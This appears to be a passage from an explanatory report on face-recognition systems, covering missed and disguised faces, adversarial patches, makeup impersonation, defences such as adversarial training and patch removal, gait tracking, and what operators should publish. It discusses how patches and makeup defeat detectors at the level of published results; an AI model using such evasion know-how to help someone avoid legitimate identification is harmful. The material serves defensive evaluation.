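| Street video, NPL test | Search of about 178,000 images, threshold 0.60 | 89% |
| Indoor ceiling camera, Das and colleagues | Nearest of 130 people, no threshold | 62.6% |
| Long-range video, BRIAR | One-to-one, one false match in 10,000 | 42% |

The two NPL figures give the fairest comparison between phone pictures and street cameras because the people, stored photographs and matching software were the same. The testers took 1,143 pictures with the kind of phone that South Wales officers use, and only five would have failed at a threshold of 0.66. On the street, the system failed on 11% of walks, even with a more lenient threshold and many frames to choose from. But the person taking the phone pictures stood in front of the volunteer and retook the picture if it was blurred or the volunteer's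 eyes were closed.

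## What can operators do about missed and disguised faces?

Operators can find more faces with better pictures, lower detection thresholds and detectors trained on covered faces, but these remedies take more computing time or produce more false detections. Defences against computed patches have worked in tests on software that detects whole people, but nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker redesigned a patch to beat a defended face detector. At gates and on phones, the most dependable remedy is a quick alternative to face recognition for people whose faces the system misses.

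### More cameras and larger pictures

Extra frames help when the cause of a miss changes from moment to moment, such as a turned head. A second camera at another angle usually helps more than extra frames from the first, because a person who blocks one view may not block the other. But a scarf or a patch can prevent detection by both cameras, and every extra camera adds false alerts.

Larger pictures help detectors find small faces. In *Face Attention Network* (2017), one detector's average precision on the hard faces in WIDER FACE rose from 54.6% with pictures 400 pixels on the short side to 86.8% at 1,000 pixels. The time per picture rose from 24 to 68 milliseconds. Increasing the size to 1,200 pixels took another 25 milliseconds and added less than one point. Graphics cards have become faster since then, but an operator still has to choose between using a computer's time for larger pictures,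 more frames or more cameras. Extra detail can also help someone wearing a patch avoid detection, because the pattern works only if enough of it reaches the detector.

### A lower detection threshold

Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 900 of them and reports 20 false faces. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds 950 and reports 200 false faces. Lowering the threshold therefore finds 50 more people but adds 180 false faces, and the share of reported faces that are real falls from 98% to 83%.

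Chen, Song and He (2017) give a measured example of this balance in *Adversarial Occlusion-aware Face Detection*. Their detector found 97.88% of 5,171 labelled faces at a setting that also produced 1,000 false detections, so about one in six of the faces it reported was false.

A quality filter can discard many false faces before they reach the matcher, but it may also discard many of the additional real faces that looser detection settings find, which tend to be small, blurred or covered. Looser settings can still help overall, as they did in the National Physical Laboratory's street test, although they also produced two more false matches there.

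A lower threshold also exposes disguises that only just work, but not a patch that brings a face's score close to zero.

### Training on covered faces

Chen and colleagues (a different Chen led the study of makeup impersonation) wanted a detector that relies less on any one part of the face. They first trained a small network to choose which features of a face to blank out, by minimising

loss = small weight × raggedness of the blanked area − detector's error

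This favours a compact area that the detector relies on most, such as the eyes or mouth. The detector was then trained to find faces with about a third of their features missing. It also learned to mark scarves, glasses, hair and hands, since a scarf at head height suggests there is a face behind it.

The detector scored 91.9% on reasonably clear faces at least 32 pixels across in MAFA, a collection of mostly covered faces. MTCNN scored 60.8% on the same faces. Training the detector without the blanking network lowered its score on the whole test set by 3.2 points, which is a better measure of what this kind of training adds than the gap with MTCNN. Blanking out too much of the face made the detector worse.

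*RefineFace* (2019), a later detector trained on WIDER FACE, scored 95.7% on the clear faces, so an operator with an old detector may gain more by replacing it than by retraining it on faces with scarves. But RefineFace's score fell to 83.9% when the test included small and badly blurred faces.

Neither test involved computed patches or people trying to hide. Nobody appears to have measured how much training on painted faces helps a detector. Work on matchers suggests that training on altered faces may protect only against similar disguises. In *FACESEC* (2021), training a matcher on faces with computed rectangles improved its resistance to patterned eyeglass frames by 80% but failed against patterned face masks.

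### Training against an attacker

A patch designer can study the retrained detector and compute a new pattern for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Adversarial training prepares for this by including the attacker in the training. At each step, the software computes a pattern that harms the current network as much as possible, then adjusts the network to cope with it:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, θ) ]

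Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x is a training picture, δ is the pattern added to it, and L is the penalty for detection errors.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied this to a detector of whole people. They added patches to the training pictures, keeping only the half of each patch that affected the penalty most, and made faint changes across the whole picture. The table gives average precision for people, with each attack computed on the detector under test.

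| Training | No attack | Printed-style patch | Patterned clothes, two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% and 0.3% |
| Patches only | Not given | 35.4% | 1.6% and 0.8% |
| Patches and faint changes | Not given | 72.8% | 24.9% and 19.5% |
| Full method | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% and 56.4% |

Training on patches alone did not help, so a vendor's statement that it has "trained on adversarial patches" is no assurance by itself. The full method lowered the score on ordinary pictures by less than one point, and Li and colleagues kept the training time close to normal by reusing calculations.

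These results come from edited image files, although the trained detector also found people in patterned clothes in most frames of four real videos. A face detector might gain less from such training, because two patches on the cheeks cover much of what it uses to find a face, while a patch on a coat leaves the head, arms and legs in view.

### Locating and covering a patch

Another defence removes patches from the image before the detector runs, leaving the detector itself unchanged. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark which pixels belong to a patch so that software can remove them. This could work well for cheek patches. In tests by Ma and colleagues, detectors consistently found faces with random patterns of the same size, so blacking out a computed patch should make it fairly harmless.

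The matcher then has to recognise a face with parts missing. *RADAP* (2023), a defence for face matchers, therefore trains the matcher on faces with irregular areas removed.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 pictures with patches, again using detectors of people. The table shows three of the defences. The scores are average precision for people across 11 detectors, and the last column covers attacks designed to defeat both the defence and the detector.

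| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per picture | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | – | – |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9% | 20.6% | 44 ms | Easily bypass it |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 71 ms | Weaken it more than PAD |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | About 30 seconds | Have little effect |

PAD held up best against adaptive attacks, but it takes 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for a live camera. It might suit an investigator with a short recording. In tests with printed patches, it also sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

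Liu and colleagues claimed that their defence withstood strong adaptive attacks, but Zheng and colleagues found that it did not. Li and colleagues found that the defence raised average precision from 37.3% to 57.1% under an adaptive patch attack but did almost nothing against patterned clothes. A buyer should give more weight to independent tests like these than to the developer's own.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures are harder to locate. Segment and Complete gave no improvement against one such design, although that design hid far fewer people to begin with. Retraining three defences on a wider variety of patches raised their average precision by about 15 points. It also helped against patterns not used in the training, and for one of these the score with Segment and Complete rose from 4.2% to 71.3%.

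A system can also raise an alarm instead of repairing the picture. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes software that inserts patterns into the picture, such as a small zebra, and checks how the detector responds. If the detector misses the zebra, something in the picture is probably interfering with it. The researchers tested this on 6,800 edited pictures and 1,960 physical ones, but they used general object detectors rather than face detectors.

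An alarm is useful at a gate, where staff can ask the person to remove the patch. It is less useful on a street, where the operator gets only a picture of someone with two printed squares on their cheeks, which a person watching the screen would notice without an alarm.

### Detecting makeup meant to impersonate

Software that only detects makeup would flag a large share of honest travellers. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, compared the live face with the stored photograph of the person the traveller claimed to be. They trained a classifier to recognise differences between the two embeddings that are typical of an impersonator in makeup. Real examples are scarce, so they used artificial ones.

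The classifier reportedly missed 0.7% of impersonators and wrongly flagged 0.7% of honest users. If one traveller in 10,000 were an impersonator, the software would probably catch that person, but it would also flag about 70 honest travellers, so staff would need a quick and polite second check.

The test used the YouTube pictures that Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues had collected. Few of the impersonations in them succeeded, so better makeup artists might be harder to catch. The method also needs a claimed identity to compare with, so it can't find someone who uses makeup to avoid a watchlist.

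### When the camera finds a body but no face

A system can run a person detector alongside the face detector and track each body from frame to frame. If someone walks towards the camera for several seconds and the system never detects a face, it can try again with a larger image or another camera, or alert a human reviewer.

At a gate this costs little. The gate expects one person, so a body without a face is a good reason to prompt another attempt. In a crowd, most faceless bodies have an innocent explanation. Suppose 10,000 people pass a street camera in a day:

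- 900 look away or down at their phones the whole time
- 300 wear scarves or masks that prevent detection
- 300 stay hidden behind other people

That makes 1,500 cases, which take more than four hours to review at ten seconds each. If a second camera finds 1,000 of the faces, the remaining 500 cases take about 83 minutes. If two of those 500 people are wearing patches to avoid the watchlist, the other 498 reviews concern somebody else. The reviewer also sees the same covered or averted face that the software missed, and often can't identify it.

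For street cameras, the check is more useful as a measurement. A count of bodies without faces would give a rough estimate of how many people are missing from the system's log. The operator would have to leave out people walking away from the camera. They would also have to check a sample by hand, because person detectors make mistakes too and can miss people in patterned clothes.

### Following clothes and gait

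A system can use clothing to track a person across cameras. If one camera records the face well enough to identify the person, the system can apply that identification to footage where the face was hidden. This fails when people change coats or wear uniforms. Gait, the way a person walks, changes less often than clothing, but the camera needs a clear view of several steps, and shoes or a heavy bag can alter it. Neither method can identify a stranger unless the operator already has a record to compare with.

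The main objection is that such tracking follows everyone, including people on no list, and that covering the face no longer protects anybody. The tracking may also avoid laws written for face recognition. MIT Technology Review reported in *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025) that US police were using a tool called Track, which follows people by features such as body size, hair, clothing and accessories. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told the magazine that this creates a new scale of privacy invasion.

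Gait raises a further problem because people can't easily change it. European data protection law counts behavioural characteristics as biometric data when software uses them to identify someone. An operator who adds gait recognition to catch a few people in disguise would therefore collect sensitive data about every passer-by.

### Gates, phones and exams

When users cooperate, taking better pictures is often the cheapest remedy. In the kiosk study by Cook and colleagues, even an old detector found nearly every face in carefully taken portraits. Operators can light the face evenly from the front, set the exposure for the face instead of a bright window behind it, and use a camera that adjusts to the person's height.

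When the system finds no face, it should tell the user what to change, such as "move closer" or "turn towards the light", rather than just report "no face found". It is reasonable to ask someone to take off a baseball cap, but a system that works only when people remove religious head coverings needs a different detector or another way to identify people.

The fallback matters most for people whom the detector misses repeatedly. Suppose a system fails to find 70 of 1,000 travellers. If an officer takes each photograph by hand in three seconds, as staff did at the US checkpoints with the faulty detector, the delays total three and a half minutes. If the gate sends those 70 people to a desk with a five-minute queue, the delays total almost six hours. Travellers with the darkest skin would be sent to the desk about 18 times as often as those with the lightest, according to the model for Cook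 and colleagues' weaker kiosk.

Ibsen and colleagues warn that a quality check at registration could prevent people with facial tattoos from enrolling. Staff should be able to override the check when they can see that the photograph is good.

A fallback also has to be as secure as the face check, because otherwise an impostor can wear a patch to reach the easier route. A phone's passcode is secure enough if it is hard to guess. In an online exam, the software could let the student start, and a person could check the saved recording afterwards. Teachers and border officers should not treat a missed face as evidence of wrongdoing.

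### What operators should publish

A matching error rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a matcher wrongly rejects 2% of usable faces in each of two groups, but the system fails to acquire 1% of faces in the first group and 8% in the second. The published rate would be 2% for both, but 3.0% of people in the first group and 9.8% in the second would fail to get through.

A useful report on a system in use would give:

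- the number of people present, counted independently of the face detector
- failure to acquire, divided into undetected faces, faces rejected by the quality filter and equipment faults
- false non-matches and false matches, measured at the same settings
- all these rates by skin tone, age, sex and height, and for people with glasses or head coverings
- the rates by distance, lighting and crowding
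- the software version, both thresholds and the number of attempts or frames

ISO/IEC's general testing standard covers the basic rates, and a part added in 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, covers measuring differences between demographic groups. The number of people in each group matters as much as the rate. If a system misses nobody in a group of n people, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 people and 0.3% for 1,000.

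Tests of disguises belong in a separate table, because people who try to avoid detection would distort the rates for ordinary users. The table should give the number of people the system found at least once during a walk, as well as the share of frames in which it found them, and include results for a random pattern of the same size for comparison. If a vendor claims that its detector resists patches, the report should also include whether the testers designed new patches against the defended version.
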